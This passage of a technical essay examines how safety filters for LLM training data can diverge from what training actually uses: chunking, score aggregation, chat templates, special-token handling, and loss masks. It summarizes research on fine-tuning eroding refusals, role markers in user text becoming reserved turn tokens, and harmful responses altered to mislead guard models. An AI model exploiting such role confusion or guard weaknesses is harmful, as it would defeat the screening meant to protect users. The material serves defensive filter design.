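windows, with the brackets meaning that the fraction is rounded up. Without overlap, $s$ equals $w$ and the guarantee shrinks to a single token, since a boundary may separate any two neighbors. Most short passages will still fall inside one window, but the developer can't rely on it for a particular passage.

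Overlap adds windows, and each one is another opportunity for a false alarm. If the filter flags a document whenever any chunk exceeds the threshold, and each of $n$ harmless chunks has an independent false-alarm rate $a$, the document's rate is

$$1-(1-a)^n.$$

The table applies these formulas to the beekeeping manual with a false-alarm rate of 1% per window.

| Window | Step | Number of windows | Passage length sure to fit | False-alarm rate for the manual |
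|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 3 | 1 | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 4 | 4,097 | 3.9% |
| 512 | 512 | 40 | 1 | 33.1% |
| 512 | 256 | 78 | 257 | 54.3% |

All four settings cover the whole manual, but the last would reject this harmless document more than half the time. To reject it only 1% of the time with 40 windows, a developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.025% per window. A higher threshold could achieve this, but the filter would then miss more of the text it should catch. This is a good reason to prefer long windows if the classifier handles them well.

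The independence assumption is usually wrong. Chunks of one document share a subject and a style, and overlapping windows share text, so false alarms tend to occur together. This makes the document's false-alarm rate lower than the formula predicts. If every chunk has rate $a$, the document's rate is at least $a$ and at most $na$, however the chunks are related. The rate per chunk may also change with chunk length, so a developer should measure $a$ on chunks of the size the filter will use, then check the estimate against a sample of long harmless documents.

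Few documents in the Deep Ignorance data would have needed many chunks. Its main pretraining dataset has about 410 million documents and 500 billion tokens, or about 1,220 tokens per document on average, and one window holds 8,192 tokens. The extra false alarms would therefore mainly affect the longest documents, such as books and manuals.

Keyword rules also depend on document length. A rule triggered by two blocklist terms is more likely to catch a long document than a short one on the same subject, because the long document has more words. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model, avoids this by setting a threshold for the ratio of profane terms, so a few isolated ones aren't enough to get a document removed.

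Chunks can also mislead a classifier because they lack context. *DataOrchestra* (2026) tells its quality-judging model that a chunk may begin or end mid-sentence and that it should not lower the score for this. Missing context may be more serious for safety. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, most false alarms came from pages that reported harmful statements or events without endorsing them. If a chunk boundary separates a quotation from the sentence that introduces it, the classifier has even less information about the writer's purpose.

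Overlapping windows don't create the ambiguity of overlapping network fragments, because the filter only scores them and nobody has to put them back together.

### Maximum, mean or first chunk

After scoring each chunk, the filter needs a rule for combining the scores into one decision about the document. Suppose it splits the beekeeping manual into three chunks of up to 8,192 tokens and removes documents that score above 0.5. The middle chunk contains a chapter on treating hives for mites, which names several pesticides, and the classifier mistakenly scores it 0.72. The other two chunks score 0.04 and 0.02.

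| Rule | Document score | Verdict | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.72 | removed | 100% |
| Mean | 0.26 | kept | 100% |
| First chunk | 0.04 | kept | 41% |

Using the maximum chunk score discards the whole manual because of one mistake. Averaging the scores dilutes the mistake, but it would also dilute a correct warning about one chunk, especially in a longer document. Scoring only the first chunk gives the right result here, but without checking the text that caused the problem.

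A developer who uses the mean also has to decide whether to weight chunks by length. The last chunk of the manual has only 3,616 tokens, and weighting raises the mean from 0.26 to 0.31.

Whether to use the mean or the maximum of the chunk scores should depend on what the filter is meant to detect. The mean suits properties of a whole document, such as its language. When Hugging Face identified the languages of its PDFs, averaging the results from every page worked slightly better than judging each document at once. The maximum suits a safety filter meant to keep out any passage of a certain kind, because one such passage makes the document unacceptable.

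Taking the maximum score across a document's chunks makes a safety filter stricter but a quality filter more lenient, because a high score from a quality classifier means that the document is worth keeping. In FinePDFs, a document could pass the test for educational value if either its beginning or its end scored well. Developers who reuse code from one type of filter for the other need to check whether a high score means keeping or removing the document.

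Removing a whole document because of one chunk also wastes good text. *FLUX* (2026) criticizes earlier pipelines for discarding good passages in otherwise noisy documents, and removes unwanted lines instead. If this takes out more than 5% of a document's tokens, FLUX rejects the whole document. Mixed documents are common. Rathi and Radford, who filtered by token instead of by document, found at least one medical token in about 77% of documents, but their document-level classifier labeled only 18% as medical.

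### Cuts and packing in the training pipeline

The coverage calculation should count only the tokens that remain after the trainer truncates an example. If a fine-tuning example exceeds 65,536 tokens, OpenAI removes the excess from the end. The same models accept 128,000 tokens at inference, so a chat that fits in ordinary use may be truncated in training.

The end of a chat often contains the reply that the example was meant to teach. If a chat has 70,000 tokens, the service keeps the first 65,536 and drops the last 4,464, so a final reply of 3,000 tokens would be lost completely. A filter that read the original file might approve or reject the example because of a reply that the model never received. OpenAI advises customers to keep the total length of the messages under the limit, which prevents the problem if they count with the right tokenizer.

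In pretraining, developers commonly join documents into one long stream and cut it into sequences of equal length, a form of packing that can use every token. The Deep Ignorance models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. If the beekeeping manual started at the beginning of a sequence, it would fill nine sequences and the first 1,568 tokens of a tenth. The next document would fill the remaining 480.

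Packing doesn't reduce coverage as long as the filter scored both documents in full, but it does change the context. Unless the trainer prevents it, the model uses the end of the manual as context when it learns the first 480 tokens of the next document, and the filter never scored the two together. Combining two unrelated documents probably has little effect on a safety verdict, but that effect is hard to rule out from their separate scores.

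Packing can also remove context that the filter had. A filter window of 8,192 tokens is as long as four of these training sequences, so the filter may classify a paragraph together with the introduction to its chapter. If the introduction falls in an earlier training sequence, the model learns the paragraph without it.

Making the training sequence the unit of selection avoids both differences. *QuRating* first turned its documents into sequences of exactly 1,024 tokens and then chose among the sequences, so the selector and the trainer used the same boundaries. However, every change to the trainer's sequence length requires new scores.

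Some packing methods drop the overflow from long examples, so the model may receive less text than the original documents contain. Developers therefore need to calculate coverage from the packed sequences, which requires software that records each token's source document and character positions.

### Files that the crawler has already cut

Some documents are incomplete before the filter or the training pipeline processes them. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web supply much pretraining data, truncates files above a size limit, which was 1 MB until the organization raised it to 5 MB in April 2025. In one crawl from early 2023, truncation affected 25.6% of PDFs but only about 2% of HTML pages, according to *FinePDFs*. PDFs tend to be larger because they often include fonts and large images, while HTML pages are mostly text.

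If a crawler truncates a long file, the filter can still score every token the model is trained on, provided that the filter and the trainer both use the truncated file. A mismatch arises if somebody downloads the complete file after filtering and trains on it, relying on the original filter score, which covers only the part the crawler saved.

For FinePDFs, Hugging Face downloaded the truncated files again before extracting or filtering their text, so its classifiers worked from the new copies. It retrieved 162 million of the 303 million candidates, and 137 million of those passed a file-type check. More than half of the candidates were lost, often because old links no longer worked. A second download can also return a different document from the one the crawler found, which is another reason to filter the new copy.

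Developers can't always tell which files are incomplete. Common Crawl marks a truncated file with the cause, which may be its length, a time limit or a lost connection. The index that Hugging Face used lacks this mark for crawls before November 2019. For those crawls, Hugging Face treated a file as truncated if it was exactly 1 MB long. This test misses files cut short by a time limit or a lost connection.

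## Chat templates and message roles

A filter can score every word of a conversation without receiving any record of who wrote each message. The training pipeline's chat template writes the roles into the sequence the model reads, but filters often format them differently or omit them.

### What a template adds

A chat template can easily add more tokens than the messages contain. Hugging Face prints the tokens of a short chat for Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba, in which the user asks what 2+2 is and the assistant answers "4." Of the 40 tokens, 9 carry the two messages. Another 10 mark the two turns, each with a start marker, a role name, an end marker and two line breaks. Qwen2.5's template, like Kimi K2.6's, also adds a default system turn, which takes up the remaining 21 tokens. This turn introduces the assistant as Qwen and calls it helpful, and the same wording appears in a prompt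 in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026).

Other templates arrange the same messages differently. *Tokenization Gotchas*, hamel.dev's guide to tokenizer errors, shows a chat formatted for Meta's Llama 2 with the same order of roles as the mole-rat chat: system, user, assistant, user, assistant. The table describes how the mole-rat chat would look under the two templates.

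| Part of the chat | Qwen2.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer concisely | A separate turn labeled "system" | Inside the first user turn, between two system tags |
| The two questions | Turns labeled "user" | Text between two instruction tags |
| The two answers | Turns labeled "assistant" | Unlabeled text after the closing instruction tag |
| Boundaries | A start and an end marker around each of the five messages | A start and an end marker around each question with its answer |

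In Llama 2's template, only a sentence's position shows that the assistant wrote it. According to Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, an early Mistral template likewise marks where user messages start and end but not where assistant messages do. Google's Gemma 2 has no system role, so *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) added one to the template and fine-tuned the model on it for its experiments. Templates also change between versions of one company's models. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* traces subtle changes from the company's first tokenizer to its third and to a later one named Tekken.

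A record stores a tool call as structured data, with the tool's name and arguments, and Qwen2.5's template turns this into JSON text between two markers. The record also has a separate role for tool results, but the template places them inside a user turn, between two tags that identify them as a tool's response. If a calculator returns "4", that output is therefore labeled "user" in the training sequence, as a person's question would be.

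### How a filter loses track of the speaker

The simplest way to give a chat to a text classifier is to join the messages with line breaks. This discards the roles, which is harmless for some rules, such as one against private phone numbers, because a number is private whoever typed it. But suppose a developer wants to remove chats in which the assistant insults a customer. "That was a silly question" breaks the rule if the assistant wrote it but is a mild apology if the user did, and the joined text is the same in both cases.

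Guard models, which developers train to judge conversations, have their own prompts, with slots for particular roles. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints a prompt for Google's ShieldGemma. Like the NVIDIA safety model's, it has room for only one user prompt and one response, so the mole-rat chat would not fit. The prompt in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) is for detecting unsafe content in user messages, and it puts the text under the label "User:". It works for screening questions, but a developer who reused it for whole training records would present the assistant's answers as the user's words.

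A guard can also take the complete conversation as one block of text. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), the classifier receives the conversation between delimiter tags, with an instruction to treat everything inside them as data. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guard whose template has a special role for the material being judged and puts the moderation instructions under the user role. Both designs separate the guard's instructions from the conversation, but in a block of text, telling the conversation's speakers apart depends on labels written in ordinary words.

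Such labels can be ambiguous. If a user asks the assistant to proofread a help-desk transcript, the message contains lines that begin with "User:" and "Assistant:". Once software has flattened the chat, nothing distinguishes the pasted labels from the ones it added, and the filter may treat one message as several. Writing the messages out as JSON would avoid this, because JSON encloses each message in quotation marks and puts a backslash before any quotation mark inside it. The filter still has to interpret that structure correctly, so a developer should test it on chats that contain transcripts.

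### Special tokens and the same characters as ordinary text

Qwen2.5's turn markers are special tokens. The tokenizer reserves the number 151644 for the marker that starts a turn. A tokenizer could also encode the marker's text as several ordinary tokens. Both versions decode to the same characters, so a filter that reads decoded text can't distinguish them, but the model has learned to treat only the reserved token as the usual start of a turn. Llama 2's instruction tag, by contrast, consists of three ordinary tokens, and in hamel.dev's example only the start and end markers around each exchange are reserved.

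*Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) traces a fault of this kind in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. As a coding agent, the model solved 42% of a set of software problems, while OpenAI had reported 62%. The model writes its reasoning, tool calls and answers in one stream and separates them with special tokens. Under a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, it sometimes produced one of these tokens in the wrong place. The server converting the stream to JSON then included the token's characters in a tool name. At the next turn, the server rebuilt the conversation from the JSON and encoded those characters as ordinary text tokens, so the malformed turn stayed in the conversation.

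In one case, the agent tried to open a file and received an error about an invalid tool name. After another failed attempt, it ran a search and skipped the lines it had set out to read. Gupta and colleagues discovered the problem because the server suddenly stopped reusing its stored work on earlier tokens, which is reusable only while those tokens match. They changed the server to report malformed output as an error and generate the turn again, and the score rose to 64.64%.

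The reverse conversion is more common. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, audited 256 chat tokenizers from the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. By default, all of them could convert a marker's characters inside a message into the reserved token. Tokenizers have a setting that should prevent this, but 56.6% still produced reserved tokens with it switched on. The setting covers only tokens that a model's files list as special, and the files often omit the markers for tool calls and reasoning.

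Three of the audited tokenizers came from OpenAI, and they behaved like the rest by default. The ordinary tokens that Gupta and colleagues found came from server code that builds gpt-oss conversations in its own way, so the result seems to depend on the encoding software as well as the model. If a training record is a harmless tutorial that quotes Qwen's start marker, one pipeline would encode the marker as ordinary text, while another would encode it as a real turn boundary in the middle of the sentence. A filter with a different vocabulary would receive plain characters in both cases. Counting the start markers can reveal the difference, because a chat of five messages under Qwen2.5's template should contain exactly five.

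### The same template with different token numbers

Two programs that follow the same template can still produce different tokens if one tokenizes the prompt piece by piece and the other tokenizes the finished string. hamel.dev compares Axolotl, an open-source fine-tuning framework that tokenizes the pieces separately and joins the results, with Hugging Face's template function, which tokenizes the finished string.

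With the Llama 2 template, the first difference is the token immediately after the start marker. This token is the opening bracket of the instruction tag, and it is 518 in Axolotl's version and 29961 in Hugging Face's. When the tokenizer encodes the tag by itself, it treats the bracket as the beginning of a word and uses a token that includes a space. It uses the token without a space when the bracket directly follows the start marker.

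A second example uses a version of Mistral 7B and a prompt made of the word "Ok", a line break and a turn marker. Encoding each part separately and joining the tokens gives three tokens. Encoding the joined text gives only two, because the tokenizer drops the line break before the marker. A developer who trained with the first method and ran the model with the second would give it prompts in a format it had not been trained on. Joining tokens makes sense for Axolotl because a loss mask also works token by token.

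Neither difference is likely to change a safety verdict, but they would cause every Llama 2 chat to fail a check that compared the filter's token numbers with the trainer's. hamel.dev recommends decoding the tokens immediately before the model receives them. This would reveal the missing line break and the extra space, but not a special token that had become ordinary text, so developers also need to inspect the token numbers.

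### Templates that rewrite earlier turns

A template may also change old messages when a chat gets longer. Let $R(m_1,\dots,m_k)$ be the tokens that a template produces from the first $k$ messages. The template preserves earlier turns if, for every $k$,

$$R(m_1,\dots,m_{k+1}) \text{ begins with } R(m_1,\dots,m_k).$$

Hugging Face tested a narrow version of this condition on 19 template families. It rendered a chat that ended in a tool call, added the tool's result, and checked whether the earlier tokens stayed the same, which they did in 18 families. The exception was Qwen3, whose template puts an empty pair of reasoning tags before the tool call when the call is the last message and removes them once a result follows. Changing one line of the template fixed this.

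The test used dummy messages without reasoning and added only tool results, so a template can pass it and still rewrite the chat when the user asks another question. Many templates do this on purpose, because old reasoning takes up space that the model could use for new text. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* explains that Qwen3's template keeps or removes earlier reasoning according to a moving checkpoint. Z.ai's models have a setting that removes the reasoning from every turn except the last. The server that Gupta and colleagues used for gpt-oss left out earlier reasoning whenever it rebuilt a conversation.

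These rules may change with a new model or training library. The community page *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* reports that the official template for Qwen 3.8 now keeps reasoning by default. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* mentions that the company's training library includes templates patched for training. A model's training template may therefore differ from the one in its download.

A check on the stored conversation may cover different text from the text used in training. Suppose a chat about beekeeping has three assistant replies, each with 500 tokens of reasoning and a short answer, and the template keeps the reasoning only in the last reply. The amount of reasoning in the training data depends on how the pipeline divides the chat.

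| Version of the chat | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| Stored record | 1,500 |
| Whole chat as one training example | 500 |
| Three training examples, each ending with a different reply | 1,500 |

If the pipeline makes one example from the chat, a filter that reads the stored record checks 1,000 tokens of reasoning that training never uses. If the pipeline makes three, each reply is the last one in its own example and keeps its reasoning, so a filter that renders the whole chat once misses 1,000 tokens. Using the model's official template doesn't solve this, because the filter also has to divide the chat as the trainer does.

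### When a difference between templates helps

A difference between two templates can sometimes be useful. Even harmless fine-tuning can make a chat model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In 2024, researchers found that deliberately using different templates for training and use could help a fine-tuned model stay safe.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. They used five templates, two without instruction tags and three with them. One of the three also included a safety prompt, a system message that tells the model to be helpful while staying safe. They made six passes over the data with each template, repeated the training with three random seeds, and tested every model under all five templates.

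To measure safety, the researchers sent each model 400 direct harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share rated 5. The table compares the safety prompt with a minimal template that has only the instruction tags.

| Template in training | Template in use | Harmful answers | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Minimal | 2.75% | 20.32% |
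| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 0.00% | 6.52% |
| Minimal | Minimal | 11.00% | 33.39% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 18.08% | 33.51% |
| Safety prompt | Minimal | 6.83% | 31.59% |
| Minimal | Safety prompt | 1.08% | 30.00% |

Using the safety prompt both during and after training gave the worst safety result in the table, worse than never using it, even though the usual advice is to keep the same template throughout. Adding the prompt only after training reduced harmful answers to about 1% but lowered math accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. A filter that reads the math problems could not have predicted these differences, because the problems were the same in every run.

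The same comparison on other models and datasets gave results in the same direction. All figures are for models with the safety prompt in use.

| Model and training data | Safety prompt also in training | No safety prompt in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, school math | 27.00% | 4.50% |
| Llama 2, general instructions (OpenOrca) | 21.50% | 2.50% |
| Llama 2, medical questions (ChatDoctor) | 3.75% | 1.50% |

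Using a different template from the one used in training is not enough on its own to keep a model safe. Models trained with the minimal template gave harmful answers 11.00% of the time under that template and 20.50% of the time under another that had instruction tags but no safety prompt. Models trained with one safety prompt and used with a different one also became noticeably less safe.

Lyu and colleagues also mixed 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers into the math data. This almost eliminated harmful answers to similar requests, whichever templates they used. On 100 requests in an unfamiliar style, the model gave harmful answers to 12% when the safety prompt was present in both training and use, and to 4% when it was present only in use. This eight-request difference comes from a single run, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The researchers could not explain why their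 method worked.

These models are old, but later work on newer ones suggests the same. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, studied distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output probabilities. They trained small Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models on harmless instructions, either with the chat template or as plain text without its markers, then prompted all of them with the chat template. The plain-text training removed the whole template, whereas the 2024 comparison removed only a safety prompt.

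| Model and safety test | Before training | Trained without chat template | Trained with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 19.18% | 51.36% |
| Qwen2.5, HarmBench | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% |
| Llama 3.2, HarmBench | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% |

The figures are the percentages of harmful requests the models complied with. Plain-text training preserved safety better in all three rows, though Llama 3.2 still became much less safe. With normal fine-tuning instead of distillation, however, Gemma 2 did worse on HarmBench after plain-text training (20.37%) than after training with the template (13.25%). Plain-text training also brought smaller gains on ordinary instructions.

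Budathoki and colleagues suggest that training on harmless chats weakens a link between the template's role markers and refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) makes such a link plausible, because it found strong internal signals of harmfulness at the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn in models from several developers. Neither result establishes that this link causes the difference between templates.

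The opposite arrangement can help when the training itself teaches safety. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They included a safety prompt during training, so that the model would produce more safe answers to reward, and removed it for testing. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. They did not isolate the effect of removing the prompt, and most of the 2024 experiments trained models on ordinary tasks rather than on refusing harmful requests, so the result doesn't contradict the 2024 work.

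Any such protection may depend on the template in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training with a system prompt that asks for an unwanted trait, so that the trait rarely appears without the prompt. A similar prompt could bring the trait back. In the distillation study, the Gemma 2 model trained on plain text complied with 19.18% of the SORRY-Bench requests under the chat template and 40.99% without it. A company that runs its own model can enforce the safer template, but users can choose the template themselves if the company publishes the weights.

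## Loss masks and the unit that is judged

A filter and a training pipeline can read the same tokens in a chat, and attribute each message to the same author, but still work in different units. Many filters give one verdict for a whole chat or document, while training computes a loss for each token and uses a loss mask to select which losses count.

### The masked loss in a six-token example

Trainers usually average the loss over the tokens with a mask of 1:

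$$\bar{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Suppose a user asks "Do bees sleep?" and the assistant answers "Yes." This chat has six tokens, not counting the role markers. The probabilities in the table are invented, and the logarithm is natural.

| Token | Written by | Mask | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do | user | 0 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| bees | user | 0 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
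| sleep | user | 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| ? | user | 0 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Yes | assistant | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| . | assistant | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The masked loss is (0.69 + 0.22) / 2, or about 0.46. If all six tokens counted, the loss would be 1.77, and more than 90% of it would come from the question. The mask also raises each answer token's weight in the average from a sixth to a half.

Changing "sleep" to "knit" leaves the mask and the two trained tokens the same, but the model will probably assign "Yes" a lower probability. If that probability falls to 0.05, the masked loss rises to about 1.61. The update then makes the model more likely to answer "Yes" when asked whether bees knit, so it learns something false. A filter that read only the trained tokens would receive "Yes." in both cases.

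The masked question therefore affects what the model learns, even though the model isn't trained to write it. The update can also change how the model processes the question, because the model predicts "Yes" from its internal representations of the earlier tokens.

### Messages with a weight of 0

In OpenAI's fine-tuning format, a customer can give an assistant message a weight of 0 or 1, and 0 turns off training on that message. One of the company's examples is a sarcastic chatbot named Marv. The user asks for the capital of France, and Marv's first answer, "Paris", has a weight of 0. The user then asks for more sarcasm, and the second answer, which has a weight of 1, adds "as if everyone doesn't know that already."

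Because of the weight of 0, the model isn't trained to produce the plain answer, but the answer stays in the record because a request to be more sarcastic makes little sense without an earlier reply. The forum thread *How to assign weights during chat based fine tuning?* quotes an OpenAI guide in which the default is to train on every assistant message, so customers have to exclude messages explicitly.

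Other services have adopted the convention. Fireworks AI's *Weighted Training* documents the same choice of 0 or 1 for messages, and a second weight that multiplies the loss of the whole example. A value of 2 doubles the example's influence, and 0 makes training ignore it. Both fields are named "weight" and differ only in their position in the record, so a filter that uses them has to interpret both correctly.

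None of these companies' documentation explains how safety screening treats a message excluded with a weight of 0. OpenAI's guide covers only the weight's effect on training, and OpenAI's description of its checks on finished models doesn't mention weights. Microsoft screens training data automatically and fails a job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, but its description of the screening doesn't mention excluded messages.

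Developers who build their own filter have to choose how it handles text that the model isn't trained to produce. Suppose a company trains a support assistant on old chats and wants to filter out rudeness. In one chat, the assistant is curt, the customer complains, and the assistant apologizes and answers properly. The company gives the curt reply a loss weight of 0 so that the model won't learn to write it. A filter that ignores the weight may still reject the chat because of that reply. If the filter deletes the reply before judging the chat, it can't see what the assistant is apologizing for. It would be better to give the filter the whole chat and mark the curt reply as context.

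### One verdict for many tokens

Error messages from fine-tuning services suggest that their filters count verdicts by example. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) quotes a message from Microsoft's service that reported 70 failures for violence and referred to line numbers, which correspond to examples in a JSONL file. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a user quotes a message from OpenAI saying that a file was blocked because it contained "too many examples" that violated its policies. Neither message shows how the filter reached its verdict on each example, which might combine several scores.

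A verdict on a whole example works much like a loss mask that has the same value everywhere. If $v$ is 1 when the filter keeps an example and 0 when it rejects it, the mask that actually applies to token $t$ is

$$m'_t = m_t \cdot v.$$

A filter that judges each token separately replaces $v$ with $v_t$, which can vary within the example. The comparison isn't exact, because rejecting a document also removes it as context, while setting a token's mask to 0 leaves the token available as context.

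Suppose a developer wants to keep recipes out of a training set, and a 1,000-token gardening article contains a 100-token recipe for tomato soup. If the filter judges the article as a whole, the developer must either lose the 900 tokens about gardening or train on the recipe. A token-level filter that catches 90% of the recipe and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would let through 10 recipe tokens and exclude 18 gardening tokens.

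Real documents are often mixed in this way. Rathi and Radford found that 37% of their documents had more than 10% medical tokens, about twice the share that their document classifier flagged. Removing the flagged documents would therefore leave many substantial medical passages in the dataset. It would also discard much nonmedical text, since only about half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

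### Scoring a response in parts

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) describes a way to give different parts of a chat response different verdicts. The method runs an ordinary guard model repeatedly as the response gets longer.

The software first gives the guard the user's prompt and the first five tokens of the response. The guard would normally answer "safe" or "unsafe". Instead of taking this answer, the software reads the guard's raw scores for the two words and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

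$$V = \frac{e^{s_{\text{safe}}}}{e^{s_{\text{safe}}} + e^{s_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

It then adds the next five tokens and scores the response again, until it reaches the end. Each group of five tokens gets the score of the response up to that point. On a set of harmless math problems, the average score stayed near 1 throughout. In a response that began with a refusal, turned harmful and ended with another refusal, the score fell during the harmful part and then recovered.

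The training program uses the score to combine two losses for each token:

$$\ell_t = V \cdot \text{CE}_t + (1-V)\cdot\lambda\cdot\text{KL}_t$$

$\text{CE}_t$ is the usual loss, $-\log p$, which trains the model to imitate the token. $\text{KL}_t$ measures how far the model's predictions at that position have moved from the original model's, so lowering it moves the model back toward its earlier behavior. The constant $\lambda$, usually 0.5 in the experiments, sets the strength of this effect.

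Suppose a token has a usual loss of 2.0 and a KL value of 0.4. With a score of 0.95, imitation contributes 1.90 to the combined loss and the pull toward the original model contributes 0.01. With a score of 0.05, they contribute 0.10 and 0.19. The model still imitates the token slightly at the lower score, because the score scales the loss and rarely reaches zero.

The researchers compared this method with a filter that used the same guard, a 2-billion-parameter model from IBM, to accept or reject whole examples. They fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 separately on two datasets. One was entirely harmful, and the other was 5% harmful examples and 95% math problems. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4o judged safe on two sets of harmful requests.

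| Training data | Method | HEx-PHI | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 75.45% | 90.19% |
| All harmful | No filter | 4.85% | 3.27% |
| All harmful | Whole examples | 56.36% | 79.23% |
| All harmful | Partial responses | 72.12% | 89.42% |
| Math, 5% harmful | No filter | 5.15% | 4.23% |
| Math, 5% harmful | Whole examples | 41.82% | 55.19% |
| Math, 5% harmful | Partial responses | 85.45% | 95.00% |

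On the all-harmful data, scoring partial responses beat whole-example filtering by 15.76 percentage points on one test and 10.19 on the other. The paper's headline improvement of 20.41% is the average of the two relative gains. The advantage was much larger on the mixed data, which is closer to what an ordinary customer might upload by mistake. Math accuracy was also slightly higher, at 36.39% compared with 34.65%.

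Whole-example filtering depended heavily on the guard. The IBM guard missed 3% of the harmful examples, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 missed 18%. Switching to Llama Guard lowered whole-example filtering's AdvBench score on the all-harmful data from 79.23% to 56.35%, but the score for the method that scores partial responses stayed at about 90%. When the researchers altered harmful responses to mislead the guard, whole-example filtering scored 14.81% and the partial-response method scored 84.62%.

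These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the smaller unit, because the method also pulls the model toward its original behavior. Under a whole-example filter, the model learns nothing from a rejected example, while this method uses the harmful text to keep the model's behavior where it was. A fairer test would give each example a single score and apply the same combined loss. The closest evidence is an experiment that varied how many tokens shared a score, again on altered responses. Going from 15 tokens per score to one raised the HEx-PHI result from 65.15% to 73.64% and the AdvBench result from 81.54% to 86.92%. Finer scoring therefore seems to help, but it probably doesn't account for the whole advantage.

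Safe training data also reduced the difference between whole-example filtering and partial scoring. When the researchers mixed math problems, harmful examples and trusted safe examples in a ratio of 9:1:1, whole-example filtering reached 94.23% on AdvBench and partial scoring reached 97.50%. Whole-example filtering gave slightly better math results. A service with good safe examples may therefore gain little from partial scoring, the more complicated method.

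The paper also gives a theoretical limit on harmfulness. If $H$ is the share of a model's responses that are harmful, then

$$H(\text{fine-tuned}) \le H(\text{original}) + \sqrt{2\varepsilon} + \delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average KL value over whole responses and $\delta$ is the guard's worst-case miss rate for a group of tokens. This provides little reassurance. The paper's own proof shows that the inequality holds without $\delta$ for any fine-tuned model, whatever the training method. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5, the square root is 1, and the limit no longer rules anything out.

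Repeated scoring takes longer than a single check, but it is fast enough for fine-tuning. With the IBM guard and eight graphics processors, scoring 100 harmful examples took 0.43 minutes when the guard scored every five tokens and 1.92 minutes when it scored every token. At the first rate, 10,000 similar examples would take about 43 minutes. A pretraining dataset with hundreds of millions of documents would need a method that uses much less compute.

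### Filtering tokens in pretraining

Rathi and Radford built a low-compute token-level filter for pretraining data and compared it with a document-level filter. They wanted to learn how well filtering prevents dangerous abilities, but small models have too little of those abilities to measure, so they used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of related subjects, especially biology. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

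Labeling individual tokens is harder than labeling documents. People can easily say whether an article is about medicine, but it is less clear whether "the" in "insert the catheter" is a medical token. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret. They used other language models to describe these features and pick out the 600 medical ones.

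A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. The label then spread to neighboring tokens on which any medical feature was active, and the software repeated this step until it labeled no more tokens. A whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" could get the label this way.

Running this procedure on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or computer security. Its F1 score on web pages was 89.4%. The document classifier scored 94.1%, so any advantage of token filtering did not come from a more accurate classifier, although the two scores measure different tasks.

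Masking and removal both kept flagged tokens out of the loss, but only removal also took them out of the context. The researchers measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown.

If a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$ predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with compute $C_b$, the slowdown is

$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

For the largest models, token removal produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. In the training recipe that Rathi and Radford used, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. So with token removal, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 20 million parameters, and with document filtering, about as well as one with 330 million.

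Both slowdowns grew with model size. The researchers also varied how much text each filter removed from the training data of 521-million-parameter models. Token filtering had the better trade-off, reducing performance on biology less for the same reduction on medicine.

The researchers also asked the largest models questions, because predicting text is a somewhat biased test of a method that changes which text the model learns to predict. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on subjects outside medicine and biology. In free answers, the token-filtered models were correct about medicine much less often. The paper gives the reduction as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another.

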